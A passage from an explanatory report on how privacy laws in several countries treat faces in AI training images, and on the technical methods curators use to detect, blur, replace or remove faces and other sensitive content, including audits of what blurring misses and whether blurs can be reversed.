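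The ANPD doubted that legitimate interest could cover posts containing so much sensitive data. It also considered Meta's explanations unclear and its objection procedure too difficult, and criticised the use of children's data without safeguards. Azevedo Sette's *AI and Personal Data* explains that the ANPD was particularly concerned about people without a Meta account because they were even less likely to learn about the training.

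The suspension lasted two months. The ANPD lifted it on 30 August after approving a compliance plan in which Meta agreed to notify Facebook and Instagram users, describe the training more precisely and tell people about their right to object, according to Digital Policy Alert. Meta also agreed to leave out under-18s' accounts while the investigation continued. The plan did not require Meta to obtain consent or blur faces.

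Brazil's position was therefore close to the one the Cologne court took on Meta a year later, with the same gap for people who appear in somebody else's post. Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* describes the Brazilian decisions as preliminary. The ANPD has been firmer about children. In December 2024 it gave the social network X five days to stop training on the data of under-18s, according to Digital Policy Alert.

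### China

Chinese law has no general legitimate-interest ground for using personal data. But the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets companies make reasonable use of information that people disclosed themselves or that others lawfully disclosed, unless the person refuses. The company needs consent if the use would seriously affect the person. The wedding picture may not have been lawfully disclosed, because the Civil Code generally requires consent to publish someone's likeness and the photographer may not have asked for it.

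A 2023 regulation on generative AI services applies the same approach to training. Under Article 7, developers must get consent if their training data contains personal information, unless another law allows the use. Biometric data and all data about children under 14 count as sensitive. A company that relies on consent to use such data must get it separately for that particular use, not as part of a bundle of terms.

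In March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security issued the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications*, which took effect on 1 June. The measures cover the use of face recognition to identify people in China but exclude research and algorithm training, according to the law firm Hunton. The American researchers who translated the measures call this exclusion a loophole that allows "apparently unrestricted use" for training.

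The exclusion frees a developer only from the duties in these measures, such as registering once it stores the facial information of 100,000 people. The 2021 law still applies, so a developer that measures faces to train a recognition model has to justify using sensitive data. But the regulators clearly chose to supervise the deployment of face recognition more closely than its development.

Two Chinese national standards on generative AI took effect on 1 November 2025. One covers services in general, and the other covers data for pre-training and fine-tuning. Both are formally voluntary, but developers have good reason to follow them because regulators assess public services before launch. The 2024 technical document behind the general standard repeats the consent rules and tells developers to inspect at least 4,000 random items by hand. At least 96 per cent of those must be free of listed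 problems, including violations of privacy and likeness rights. In a set of a billion pictures, a 4 per cent failure rate would leave 40 million unacceptable items, so this check could easily miss what Hong and colleagues found in CommonPool.

The rule for cars is much more specific. Cameras on a moving car film passers-by, and the company can't ask them for consent. Since October 2021, a company that needs such footage for driving safety has had to anonymise it before sending it out of the car, by deleting the frames that identify people or masking their faces. Developers train driving models on servers, not in the car, so in practice the footage reaches them masked. Exterior video that shows faces or number plates also counts as "important data", which companies must store in China and can't export without a security assessment.

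### South Korea

South Korea's regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), accepts that developers can train on public personal data without consent. Its July 2024 guide listed legitimate interest as a possible legal basis, according to the legal research institute KLRI, and its later guidelines on generative AI confirmed this. These guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Baker McKenzie expects them to influence the PIPC's investigations.

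The test as written is stricter than the European one, because the developer's interest must clearly outweigh the person's rights. The PIPC has also warned that indiscriminate scraping can infringe those rights even when the data is public, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Guidelines for the Processing of Personal Information for Generative AI Development*.

In Korea, a photograph of a face is ordinary personal data, but features that a company extracts from it to identify the person are sensitive data, and using them generally requires separate consent. Choi (2026) reported in iNews24 that the PIPC plans to keep this requirement while relaxing some other consent rules.

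Video that cars and robots record in the street has its own rules. Developers must in principle pseudonymise it before training, for example by pixelating faces, according to The Asia Business Daily's *To Use Videos Filmed by Autonomous Vehicles and Robots for AI*. A company that can't do its research without the original video can apply to the regulatory sandbox, which suspends specific rules for individual projects, normally for two years and at most four.

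In 2024 Woowa Brothers, Kakao Mobility, 42dot and the robot maker Neubility got permission to develop self-driving systems with unblurred video, according to The Asia Business Daily. In May 2026 Neubility received approval for a project that uses original video to improve how its delivery robots perceive their surroundings and to check that they stop and swerve safely. Neubility may not use the video to identify anyone, and it must protect the footage and manage it step by step, according to the newspaper's *Delivery Robots to Train With Unaltered Footage, Boosting Autonomous Driving Safety*.

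The PIPC wants to loosen the sandbox conditions too. In January 2026 it announced a plan to let companies decide, on their own responsibility, where they need original video, The Asia Business Daily reported. The decision would then rest with the companies, which gain the most from allowing wide use of the original video.

On 20 August 2026 the National Assembly went further and created a permanent exception for AI development. Supporters argue that driving systems must learn from people's posture and small movements, which masking can obscure. Companies will be able to reuse personal data they lawfully collected if anonymised or pseudonymised data would not be enough and the project has a public or social benefit. They must also add safeguards and get the PIPC's approval, which should take up to 30 days for a new kind of project and 15 for one similar to an earlier case, according to ZDNet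 Korea's report on the vote (2026).

Jang (2026) adds that the risk to people's privacy must be markedly low. Projects with sensitive data may need a risk assessment first, and the PIPC can restrict a company that doesn't start within six months of approval. A draft decree of 23 November would require companies to name a responsible person and delete the data once they no longer need it (Segye Ilbo, 2026). The public can comment on the draft until 4 January 2027 (Newspim, 2026). Companies still need the sandbox until the exception takes effect on 9 March 2027.

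Min, a privacy lawyer, asks in *Trusting the Regulator, Not the Rules* who will supervise the PIPC. The question is fair, because the terms "social benefit" and "markedly low" leave the PIPC a lot of discretion, and pedestrians have no part in the procedure. Outsiders can still check some of this, because companies must describe their use of the exception in their privacy policies and the PIPC must publish information about how the exception is working.

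The exception covers only data that a company collected lawfully, so it won't help someone who scraped the wedding picture unlawfully. It will matter most to companies that already hold camera footage or customers' pictures.

### Japan

Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information lets companies collect ordinary personal information without consent if they state their purpose. They generally need consent to collect sensitive information, such as medical history, and to give others personal data from a database. Public photographs have no blanket exemption, but a company can collect sensitive information without consent if certain parties, including the person concerned and the press, have made it public.

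A 2026 amendment widens these freedoms. The government published it as law on 17 July, and it must take effect within two years, according to MenuMenu's blog (2026). Companies will be able to share personal data and collect publicly available sensitive information without consent if they use the data only to compile statistics, according to One Asia Lawyers' *Overview and Key Points of the Cabinet Decision on Amendments* (2026). Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) explains that this includes AI development if it counts as compiling statistics.

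It is unclear how much image training will qualify for the exception. A developer could plausibly argue that a CLIP-type model learns statistical relations between pictures and words, but that argument is harder to make for an image generator that can reproduce the guest's face. A company that uses the exception will have to publish information about it and, when it shares data, sign a written agreement with the recipient. MenuMenu found no requirement for the regulator's prior approval, which is the main difference from South Korea.

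The amendment is stricter about facial feature data. Companies will have to give notice before they handle it, and offering an opt-out won't be enough to let them pass it to others. People will also find it easier to make a company stop using it. For children under 16, companies will have to deal with a parent or guardian and give priority to the child's best interests, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026). The amendment also introduces administrative fines, as Baker McKenzie (2026) noted when the cabinet submitted the bill.

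### India

India has the broadest exemption for personal data that people publish themselves. Section 3(c)(ii) of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 excludes data that the person concerned has "made or caused to be made publicly available", along with data that somebody else had a legal duty to publish. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Five ways in which the DPDPA could shape the development of AI*, this goes further than similar provisions elsewhere because the whole act does not apply to such data. Someone who posts a public selfie could not use the act to have it deleted from a training set.

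The wedding picture stays protected because the guest didn't publish it and the photographer wasn't legally required to. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva warns developers not to assume that a dataset is outside the act just because anyone can view it.

The act could protect children less than adults. Its term for a data subject, "data principal", includes the parents of a child. If a parent posts a child's birthday picture on an open blog, a developer could therefore argue that the data principal has published it. No court has settled this, but the argument is stronger in India than in Europe, where the exception for published data doesn't mention parents.

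When the exclusion doesn't apply, developers will usually need consent, because the act has no general ground of legitimate interest. It exempts research that meets government standards and doesn't lead to decisions about a particular person. Darugar and Rajkotwala (2026) argue that this exemption and the exclusion for public data don't together give blanket permission for AI training, and they want clearer limits on its scale. The act has no category of sensitive data, so a face gets no more protection than a postal address.

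The government has told parliament that companies which scrape public data must still comply with consent and other duties, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. This adds to the uncertainty because it is hard to reconcile with the text. The Internet and Mobile Association of India complains that developers can't feasibly check whether people published their data themselves, though two of its members, Reliance Jio and Culver Max Entertainment, did not share the views in its submission, according to Inc42's *IAMAI Flags Concerns Over DPDP Act Clause Impacting AI Model Training*. The association is right that checking is difficult, but that is also a reason not to presume that the exclusion covers a scraped set.

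India's government brought some provisions of the DPDP Act into force in November 2025, as Storyboard18's *India's DPDP rollout still leaves AI training and bias* (2025) reported. It delayed Section 3 and most duties by 18 months. Until these take effect, rules from 2011 treat biometric information as sensitive but exclude anything freely available in the public domain.

### Australia

Australia's Privacy Act does not require a European-style legal ground. An organisation can collect ordinary personal information if it reasonably needs it for its activities and collects it lawfully and fairly. It generally needs consent to collect sensitive information, which includes information about health, ethnic origin and religion, as well as biometric information intended for automated identification.

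In October 2024 Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), published guidance on training generative models. The OAIC told developers not to assume that they can use data because it is public. It also warned that many photographs of people contain sensitive information, so developers may need consent to scrape them. Developers could therefore need a guest's consent to use a wedding picture even if no software measures the guest's face, for instance because the picture shows the guest's ethnic origin or religious dress. The guidance isn't binding, but it is stricter on ordinary pictures than the rules in Japan or Korea.

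Consent matters less if a company can make the data anonymous enough. Between 2020 and 2022 I-MED, Australia's largest radiology chain, gave patients' scans to Annalise.ai, its joint venture with the AI company Harrison.ai. Annalise.ai used them to train a diagnostic model. The OAIC, Australia's privacy regulator, made inquiries after media reports in September 2024. Van Boom reported in Capital Brief that a spokesperson said at the time that it would often be difficult to show that patients reasonably expected their scans to be used this way.

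The OAIC never had to decide that question, because it concluded in its report on the inquiries that the data was no longer personal information. I-MED had removed or obscured text in the scans, replaced patient identifiers with codes and shifted dates, and its contract barred attempts to identify anyone. The OAIC ended its inquiries without opening an investigation. *AI is increasingly invading our medical privacy*, by the consumer group CHOICE, objects that the patients neither knew nor consented.

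The outcome gives developers a reason to invest in de-identification, but it offers little guidance on photographs from the web. A chest scan identifies its patient mainly through the accompanying text and records, whereas the wedding guest is recognisable from the picture. The University of Melbourne's guidance on the case notes that the underlying test is whether a person is "reasonably identifiable". The guest would still be identifiable under that test if their name and the date were removed.

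### Canada

Canada's federal privacy law and the provincial laws in Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec normally require consent. None of these laws includes legitimate interest as a general alternative to consent. The federal exception for publicly available data covers a short list of sources, such as directories, court records and publications to which the person supplied the information. Regulators treat biometric data as sensitive, and Quebec law expressly requires consent before a company uses such data to verify identity.

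Clearview AI, the face search company, tested the exception. In 2021, the federal and provincial commissioners found that it had collected Canadians' pictures without consent and for inappropriate and unreasonable purposes, according to the law firm Torys (2025). In December 2021, Alberta's commissioner ordered the company to stop offering its service in the province and to delete Albertans' pictures and face measurements. British Columbia and Quebec issued similar orders, and a British Columbia court upheld that province's order in December 2024.

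In the Alberta ruling of 8 May 2025, Justice Feasby rejected Clearview's argument that the law could not reach a company without servers in the province, because Clearview had served local police forces and used Albertans' data, as the law firm Gowling WLG explains. He let the order stand, but held that parts of the provincial law violated freedom of expression because the consent requirement was so broad that it also covered ordinary search engines. He widened the exception to that requirement by striking out words that tied "publication" to magazines, books and newspapers.

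Sookman (2025), a Canadian technology lawyer, reads the ruling as letting search engines freely use what people publish about themselves. The ruling does not bind the federal commissioner, but according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, there is strong support for the view that the federal exception is also unconstitutional.

A developer could use the same reasoning to defend training on public selfies. It would still need a reasonable purpose, a requirement Clearview failed to meet, but an image generator would be more likely to pass that test than a face search engine. But the wider exception doesn't cover the wedding picture, because it applies only if one can reasonably assume that the person shown supplied the information.

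### Where the rules conflict

The table gives the position in December 2026 and marks rules that have not started to apply.

| Country | Is a public photograph exempt? | Is a face specially protected? | Can a developer train without consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | No, though self-published data needs no consent | Yes, as biometric data | Yes, on legitimate interest, but not with sensitive data |
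| China | No, but the law allows reasonable use of lawfully disclosed data | Yes, once measured | Only on limited grounds; car footage needs masking |
| South Korea | No | Yes, once measured to identify someone | Yes, on legitimate interest; unblurred street video needs a permit |
| Japan | No | Stricter rules due by July 2028 | Usually, for ordinary data; wider exception due by July 2028 |
| India | Yes, if the person published it (from May 2027) | No | Rarely, unless an exemption applies |
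| Australia | No | Yes, if meant for automated identification | Yes, for ordinary or de-identified data |
| Canada | Only in narrow cases, wider in Alberta | Yes, in regulators' practice | Rarely |

The rules conflict most over street video. A company that films pedestrians in Shanghai to train a driving model must mask their faces before the footage leaves the car. If it also films in Seoul for the same model, it can apply to leave faces there unmasked. The South Korean government has given several companies that permission because it expects unmasked footage to improve driving systems.

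The two countries' rules don't directly conflict, because the company can mask everything, but it then loses the benefit of the Korean permit. If it leaves faces unmasked in the Seoul footage, it can't collect matching footage in Shanghai, and the permit doesn't by itself allow it to share the video. Korean applicants for the new exception will have to explain any transfer abroad, and under the draft decree they would have to delete the data once they no longer need it. A public dataset with unmasked faces would be hard to reconcile with either condition.

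The rules also conflict on sensitive pictures that are already public. Once Japan's amendment applies, a developer whose work counts as statistics will be able to collect the captioned photograph of a child in hospital without consent. In Australia the same developer would generally need consent, and in Brazil it could not rely on legitimate interest. For an adult's public selfie, the rules differ most between India and Canada. India's act won't apply to the picture, while the commissioners in Canada have refused to treat social media as a publication under federal law.

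## How are faces and other sensitive content found and removed?

Developers have legal reasons to hide faces and delete names before training, such as passing the European necessity test or following the Chinese rule on car footage. Their software looks for sensitive content, then deletes the picture, alters part of it or leaves it unchanged, according to rules the curator has set.

### Finding faces

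A face detector is a neural network trained on pictures in which people drew boxes around the faces. In a new picture, it checks thousands of overlapping positions and sizes, and for each one it outputs the coordinates of a box and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Most boxes score close to zero. The software discards every box below a threshold and merges boxes that overlap heavily, because they probably mark the same face.

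A low threshold catches more real faces, including small, shadowed or half-hidden ones, but also more things that only look like faces. Recall (the share of real faces that the detector finds) rises, while precision (the share of its finds that are right) falls. Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026), in *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, ran the free blurring tool EgoBlur at two thresholds on 300 street pictures. They counted a face or number plate as covered if the blur hid at least 80 per cent of its bounding box.

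| Threshold | Faces covered, of 349 | False alarms | Plates covered, of 610 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (default) | 149 | 3 | 248 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 209 | 148 | 389 | 36 |

Lowering the detection threshold covered 60 more faces and caused 145 more false alarms. This is usually worthwhile for privacy, because a false alarm only blurs a patch of wall or hedge, while a missed face goes into the training set.

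CommonPool's curators used SCRFD, a free face detector, with a threshold of 0.3. They compared it with Rekognition, a paid Amazon service, on 3,293 random pictures, and counted a picture as a success only if the software found every clearly visible face. SCRFD had a precision of 75.87 per cent and a recall of 90.53 per cent, compared with 86.09 and 93.75 per cent for Rekognition. For every 1,000 pictures with visible faces, SCRFD would miss at least one face in about 95 and wrongly flag about 290 other pictures. Rekognition would miss at least one face in about 62 and wrongly flag about 150 other pictures.

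The curators chose SCRFD anyway, probably for its speed and low cost, according to Hong and colleagues. Even at a hundredth of a US cent per picture, a paid service would cost $1.28 million for 12.8 billion pictures. The curators also saved computing time by shrinking each picture to fit within 224 by 224 pixels before looking for faces. In a group photo 1,000 pixels wide, a face 50 pixels across shrinks to about 11, which leaves little detail for the detector to use.

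Small faces are a problem for any detector. Buettner and colleagues built a system that ignores faces smaller than 8 by 8 pixels. When they switched this limit off, the system covered one more face in their street pictures, and false alarms rose from 149 to 675. They cite evidence that people can't recognise strangers at such low resolution, but accept that an acquaintance or a computer might recognise the person.

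Extra information about a scene can reduce the trade-off between missed and false detections. nuScenes, a public dataset of driving images, set its detectors to catch as much as possible, then kept only the detections that overlapped an object already located in three dimensions. This check would usually reject a patch of tree that the detector mistook for a face.

Newer systems work from written prompts. Buettner and colleagues built one using SAM 3, a model that outlines whatever the prompt names, such as "face" or "license plate". Their system also enlarges the image of each vehicle and searches it again, because a distant plate may be only a few pixels high. On a public test set not used for tuning, it covered 97.8 per cent of faces and 95.5 per cent of plates. But it needs about three seconds per picture on a powerful graphics card. At that speed, one card would take about 1,200 years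 to process CommonPool, so the method suits car footage much better than web-scale datasets.

*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a set of 328,239 pictures of data-centre hardware, used SAM 3 to find people and licence plates photographed by accident. SAM 3 flagged 1.1 per cent of the pictures. In a manual check of 404 flagged pictures, the blurring had a precision of 94.4 per cent and a recall of 91.8 per cent. The true recall could be lower, because the check did not cover pictures in which SAM 3 had missed everything it should have flagged.

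### Delete, hide or keep

Once the software has found something, the curator needs a rule for what to do with it. *LENS* (2025), a set of pictures for testing how well models reason, uses a sensible one: blur or mask a sensitive item if it is incidental to the picture, and exclude the picture if the item is its main subject. Under this rule, a passport lying on a table at the wedding would be blurred, but a scan of a passport would be excluded, since hiding the personal details would leave almost nothing. More than 20 trained people also looked at every picture.

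Some curators treat famous people differently. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) used a vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, to remove pictures that clearly showed a private individual's face but keep those of politicians, celebrities, athletes and well-known influencers. This seems to fit public figures' lower expectation of privacy, but the model can apply the rule only by recognising people. Face detection doesn't require recognising anyone, so it avoids the European rules on biometric data. The model may also mistake someone who is famous only in Peru for a private person, or a private person for a public figure.

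### Four ways to hide a face

Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, a paper from Meta, write the usual methods in one notation. X is the picture, as a grid of numbers. M is the mask, a grid of the same size with a 1 for every pixel in the face region and a 0 everywhere else. The sign ⊙ means multiplying two grids pixel by pixel, so X ⊙ (1 − M) keeps everything outside the face. A second term then fills the hole:

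- Black-out: X ⊙ (1 − M) + 0 ⊙ M. Every pixel in the face becomes black. The paper calls this cropping, although the picture keeps its size.
- Gaussian blur: X ⊙ (1 − M) + (X ∗ G) ⊙ M. Each pixel in the face becomes a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. G holds the weights, which follow a bell curve, and ∗ is the averaging operation, known as convolution.
- Pixelisation: X ⊙ (1 − M) + P ⊙ M. P is the picture divided into m × n blocks, with every pixel in a block set to the block's average.
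- Pixelisation with noise, or DP-Pix: X ⊙ (1 − M) + (P + N) ⊙ M. N adds a random number to each block, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

This example uses a row of eight grey pixels, where 0 is black and 255 is white, with a face covering the middle four. The blur uses the weights ¼, ½ and ¼, a simple stand-in for a bell curve, so the first blurred pixel is (180 + 2 × 40 + 100) / 4 = 90. The random numbers used for the last line were +9 and −6.

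| Version | The eight pixels |
|---|---|
| Original | 200, 180, 40, 100, 60, 140, 180, 200 |
| Mask | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Black-out | 200, 180, 0, 0, 0, 0, 180, 200 |
| Gaussian blur | 200, 180, 90, 75, 90, 130, 180, 200 |
| Pixelisation, two blocks | 200, 180, 70, 70, 100, 100, 180, 200 |
| Pixelisation, one block | 200, 180, 85, 85, 85, 85, 180, 200 |
| Two blocks with noise | 200, 180, 79, 79, 94, 94, 180, 200 |

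Nothing of the face survives the black-out. The blurred row looks quite different from the original, but all the information is still in it. Someone who knows the weights and can see the neighbouring pixels has four equations for the four hidden values, and the only solution is 40, 100, 60 and 140. (Real blurring software rounds its results, which makes this harder.)

Pixelisation throws information away, since the two pixels behind the first block could have been 40 and 100, 100 and 40, or any other pair that averages 70. If one block covers the whole face, only the face's average brightness remains. Adding noise makes the averages uncertain too. Mahloujifar and colleagues tried one block for the whole face, and a grid of 4 × 4 blocks with noise of σ = 0.04. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this noise level is about ten steps on the scale used here.

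Larger faces need a stronger blur. CommonPool's script follows a method developed for ImageNet and sets the blur radius to a tenth of the diagonal of the box around the face, or about 14 pixels for a face 100 pixels square. Buettner and colleagues use a radius of 30 pixels for a face of that size. They paint number plates solid white rather than blurring them, so that nobody can work out the number by combining several video frames.

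A tight box around a face can leave the chin, ears and hair visible. EgoBlur enlarges its boxes by 15 per cent before blurring, and deface, another free tool, by 30 per cent.

### Replacing the person

Generative replacement swaps a real face for an invented one. The picture still looks like an ordinary photograph, which helps if a model needs to learn what people look like. DeepPrivacy2, for example, detects faces and bodies and generates new ones in their place.

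Buettner and colleagues' system includes an optional step that replaces each head with a generated one. The software blurs the head before passing the picture to the image generator, so the generator never receives the real face. A 3D model of the person's body shows which way the head is turned, and the generator draws a new head at the same angle. The system also supplies a synthetic reference face for each person to keep a pedestrian's identity consistent between video frames. Heads under 24 pixels stay blurred. The replacement step adds about four seconds per picture.

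Mahloujifar and colleagues caution that this approach may be too slow for large sets, and that its privacy depends partly on the pictures the generator learned from. If the generator has memorised somebody's face, it could replace one real person's face with another's.

These methods also leave the rest of the picture alone, including name badges, letters and posters. Dinh and Jin (2026), in *Unsafe2Safe*, drop the mask and have software edit the whole picture. Suppose the wedding guest has red hair and a hearing aid and is dancing under a banner with the couple's names. The method then works as follows:

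1. A vision-language model compares the picture with a list of privacy criteria and flags it.
2. The same model writes two captions. The private one describes everything, while the public one says only that a guest is dancing under a banner at a wedding.
3. A language model reads the public caption and invents details to go with it, perhaps grey hair, glasses and a banner reading "Congratulations". It turns these into an editing instruction.
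4. An image editor receives the original picture, the public caption and the instruction, and draws a new version.

The public caption is meant to keep the editor from changing too much. Editing models tend to follow the instruction and give little weight to anything else, so Dinh and Jin also built a version with an extra component that makes the editor use the caption and the instruction together.

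The editor still changes much of the picture. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the edited pictures of indoor scenes scored about 0.65 against their originals, compared with 0.96 for DeepPrivacy2. Dinh and Jin regard the lower score as a sign of stronger privacy. This is partly right, because their method alters posters and other text that face-only tools leave readable. But without a mask, the editor may also have changed things that weren't private.

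A picture that the first step doesn't flag goes into the set unedited. On a test set of pictures with known private content, that step had a recall of 97.5 per cent and a precision of 79.3 per cent, because Dinh and Jin deliberately accepted false alarms. They call the missed share negligible, which is reasonable for a few thousand pictures, but with a billion private pictures it would mean 25 million misses. Recall was lower for faces alone, at 85 per cent, and more than half of the flags for vehicles were wrong.

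### Text, captions and camera data

Curators can find documents by extracting the text from each image and searching it with Presidio, as Hong and colleagues did in their audit of CommonPool. PaddleOCR was the most effective of the free programs they compared for extracting text.

Presidio's false alarms matter little in an audit where people check the results, but they make it a poor tool for automatic deletion. It flagged a name in the text extracted from 3.3 million pictures, about a third of those the researchers had downloaded, and an address in 1.4 million. Deleting every flagged picture would remove a large part of the set to eliminate a small number of passports.

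Hiding only the private words is less wasteful. *Vision Language Model Helps Private Information De-Identification in Vision Data* (2026) describes a vision-language model trained to find them, with patient details in medical images as a main example. The model reads the text, identifies the private parts and outputs a box around each, which other software then masks.

*According to Me* (2026), a test of how well models answer questions about someone's personal records, combined several of these methods. A vision-language model labelled each picture "safe", "sensitive" or "private", looking for identity documents, bank cards, intimate moments and children in sensitive situations. Software blurred the faces in the safe ones. People then checked every picture, blurred the faces the software had missed, and hid names on conference badges, ticket numbers, receipts and computer screens in the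 background.

Names in captions need separate treatment. A curator can delete them with a tool like Presidio or replace the whole caption. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) used four vision-language models to write new captions for a set of 103.8 million pictures that they built to train image generators. The aim was better captions rather than privacy, but a developer who trains only on the new captions also avoids most of the names in the alt-text. Some names may come back if a model copies one from a sign or recognises a celebrity. Captioning also takes a lot of computing, and used about 79 per cent of the project's 175,000 hours of graphics-card time.

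Location data is the easiest to remove, because a curator only has to save the picture again without its Exif tags. CommonPool's download script stores copies of the tags, so developers who use it must delete those too.

E-Waste-Bench keeps the web address of every picture because the address is needed to handle removal requests. But as long as the original stays online, anyone can use the address to find the unblurred version of a blurred picture.

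Copies of a picture at other web addresses also complicate removal. Aubin and colleagues looked for them with a model that recognises cropped or flipped copies, and removed 5.2 million near-duplicates that simpler methods had missed. If the wedding venue had reposted the photographer's picture, this check would probably have caught it. Meta used the same model on the training pictures for its Llama 3 models, partly for privacy, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

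### Nudity and abuse images

Nudity filters come in two main kinds. One kind, which includes NudeNet, works like a face detector but draws boxes around body parts. *Haste Makes Waste* (2026), a study of image generators, counted a picture as unsafe if NudeNet found any of five exposed body parts with a confidence of 0.2 or more. The other kind gives the whole picture a single score. LAION supplies such scores with its data, and the study trained only on pictures that scored below 0.2, which kept over 90 per cent of the starting set.

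CommonPool's curators chose a stricter threshold of 0.1 for a similar score. Their filter flagged 14.4 per cent of 40,000 random pictures, while Google's commercial filter flagged 3.5 per cent as likely to be sexually explicit. Most of the extra pictures their filter flagged were presumably harmless.

Aubin and colleagues used three classifiers and removed a picture if any of them flagged it. From the LAION part of their set, they also removed any picture that was no longer in Re-LAION, the cleaned version of LAION. Together these steps removed 2.1 per cent of the pictures.

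Which images get flagged still depends heavily on the classifier. *No Safe Dose* (2026) ran four general safety classifiers on 1.5 million photographs from the finished MONET set. Each classifier flagged between 0.94 and 3.38 per cent of the photographs, and together they flagged 6.1 per cent. The four individual shares add up to only slightly more, 6.6 per cent, so the classifiers mostly flagged different photographs.

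According to *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated abuse images, developers try to keep images of child sexual abuse out of training data by avoiding websites known to host them, comparing their pictures with databases held by outside organisations, and using classifiers to look for images that nobody has reported yet. They use these methods because they can't simply collect such images and train a filter on them.

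The comparison relies on perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which summarise what a picture looks like. Resizing or compressing the picture changes its perceptual hash only slightly, whereas an ordinary hash, like the one in CommonPool's table, changes completely if a single pixel does. The software treats two perceptual hashes as a match if they are close enough.

Even if developers deleted every abuse image from the training data, a generator could still produce sexual images of children by combining what it learned from legal pornography with what it learned from ordinary pictures of children. To reduce this risk, some developers also use nudity filters to remove adult material.

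### What developers say they do

Google Street View was the first service to blur faces and number plates on a large scale, and several driving datasets have since done the same. Argoverse 2 blurs both, and A2D2 blurs pedestrians' whole heads.

Meta stated in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it blurred faces in all the pictures it used to train the models' image recognition, and scanned those pictures for abuse images with PhotoDNA and its own classifiers. The statement does not cover Meta's later models or its image generators.

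Two recent datasets for image generators keep the faces. Aubin and colleagues estimate that people make up over a fifth of MONET's content, and they supply the position of each detected face so that developers can leave those pictures out. *EmoScene* (2026), a dataset for generating pictures with a particular mood, records how many people a picture shows but not who they are, and promises a way to opt out. Neither choice is surprising, because blurring may be worse for image generators. CommonPool's curators blur faces by default, but they were mainly interested in recognition models and warned that blurring could do more harm to models that have to draw faces.

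Much less information is available about commercial image generators because, as *Haste Makes Waste* points out, their makers usually don't disclose details of their training data.

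## How much does removal miss, and can it be undone?

CommonPool is one of the few web-scale datasets whose face blurring outsiders can check, because its table records where the software found faces. Hong and colleagues estimate that the software found no faces in at least 100 million pictures of people. Even when the software does find a face, someone may be able to reverse the blur or recognise the person from the rest of the picture.

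### Counting the missed faces

The researchers ran Rekognition, Amazon's paid face detector, on 100,000 random images from CommonPool and compared its results with those of SCRFD, the free detector that CommonPool's curators had chosen instead. Rekognition reported at least one face in 1,445 images where SCRFD reported none. The researchers looked at all 1,445 and confirmed human faces in 854, found drawings or cartoons in 357, and judged the other 234 to be false alarms.

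Scaling the 854 up to the whole set gives:

854 ÷ 100,000 × 12.8 billion ≈ 109 million pictures

Allowing for sampling error, with the same correction as in their résumé count, Hong and colleagues put the range at 100 to 119 million.

The true number is probably higher, because this method can't count a face that both detectors missed. It also leaves out pictures in which SCRFD found some faces but not others. Rekognition found extra faces in roughly 1,500 such pictures, which nobody checked by hand. If the share of real human faces was the same as in the 1,445, the estimate would rise by more than 100 million pictures.

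Most of the missed faces are small. In a majority of the pictures, they covered less than 400 square pixels (about 20 by 20), and a stranger would struggle to recognise anyone at that size. But the researchers also found many sharp, high-quality faces. Of the 854 pictures, 155 included a location, 52 included a name and 48 clearly showed a child under 13. Scaled up to the whole set, that is very roughly 20 million, 7 million and 6 million pictures. Some of the pictures were screenshots showing an unblurred profile picture beside the person's full name.

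Hong and colleagues compared 400 pictures in which SCRFD missed a face with 400 in which it detected one. The missed faces were smaller and had darker pixels on average, and Rekognition estimated them to be younger. The differences were statistically significant, but Rekognition's age estimates are unreliable, and dark pixels can come from poor lighting as well as dark skin.

Among the samples whose captions disclosed a named person's religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, 139 showed a face. SCRFD had marked no face in 20 of those images, so the default script would have left about one in seven unblurred, next to the person's name.

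### What a better detector would leave

Rekognition found faces in about 19,000 of the 100,000 pictures, so CommonPool has roughly 2.4 billion pictures with faces. A detector with 99.9 per cent recall would miss one in a thousand of these, or 2.4 million. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of recall.

| Recall | Pictures with a missed face |
|---|---|
| 90.53 per cent (SCRFD in the curators' test) | 230 million |
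| 97.8 per cent (the SAM 3 system, on street pictures) | 53 million |
| 99.9 per cent | 2.4 million |
| 99.99 per cent | 240,000 |

The first row agrees fairly well with the audit. The curators' test counted partly blurred pictures as failures, and the audit's 109 million pictures plus the roughly 100 million partly blurred ones come to nearly the same total. The curators could have estimated the scale of the problem from their own test before they released the set.

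The second row understates how often a photo contains a missed face, because that test counted faces one by one. A group photo with ten faces has ten chances of a miss.

People can catch what software misses, as they did for *According to Me*, but only in a small set. They would also have to check the pictures in which the detector found no faces, because that is where the missed faces are. At five seconds per picture, checking all of CommonPool would take one person nearly 10,000 working years.

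### Reversing a blur

Blurring spreads out the details of a face but keeps them in the picture, whereas pixelisation discards the differences within each block. Mahloujifar and colleagues tested whether this makes blurs reversible with what they call a reversal attack. Their software starts with a random guess at the original, blurs it, compares the result with the published picture, and adjusts the guess until the two match. With a light blur, a guess that matches closely also tends to resemble the original. With pixelisation, a vast number of images match perfectly, including the pixelised picture itself, because pixelising it again changes nothing. A perfect match therefore doesn't show that the guess resembles the face.

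They also express the difference mathematically. Let P₁ stand for all the pictures someone might take of one person, and P₂ for those of another. The Rényi divergence D measures how easily the two can be told apart, with 0 meaning not at all. If M is the method of hiding the face, then:

- for an exact blur, D(M(P₁), M(P₂)) = D(P₁, P₂), so the two people stay as distinguishable as before;
- for pixelisation, D(M(P₁), M(P₂)) ≤ D(P₁, P₂), so they become harder to tell apart or stay the same;
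- for a black-out, D(M(P₁), M(P₂)) = 0.

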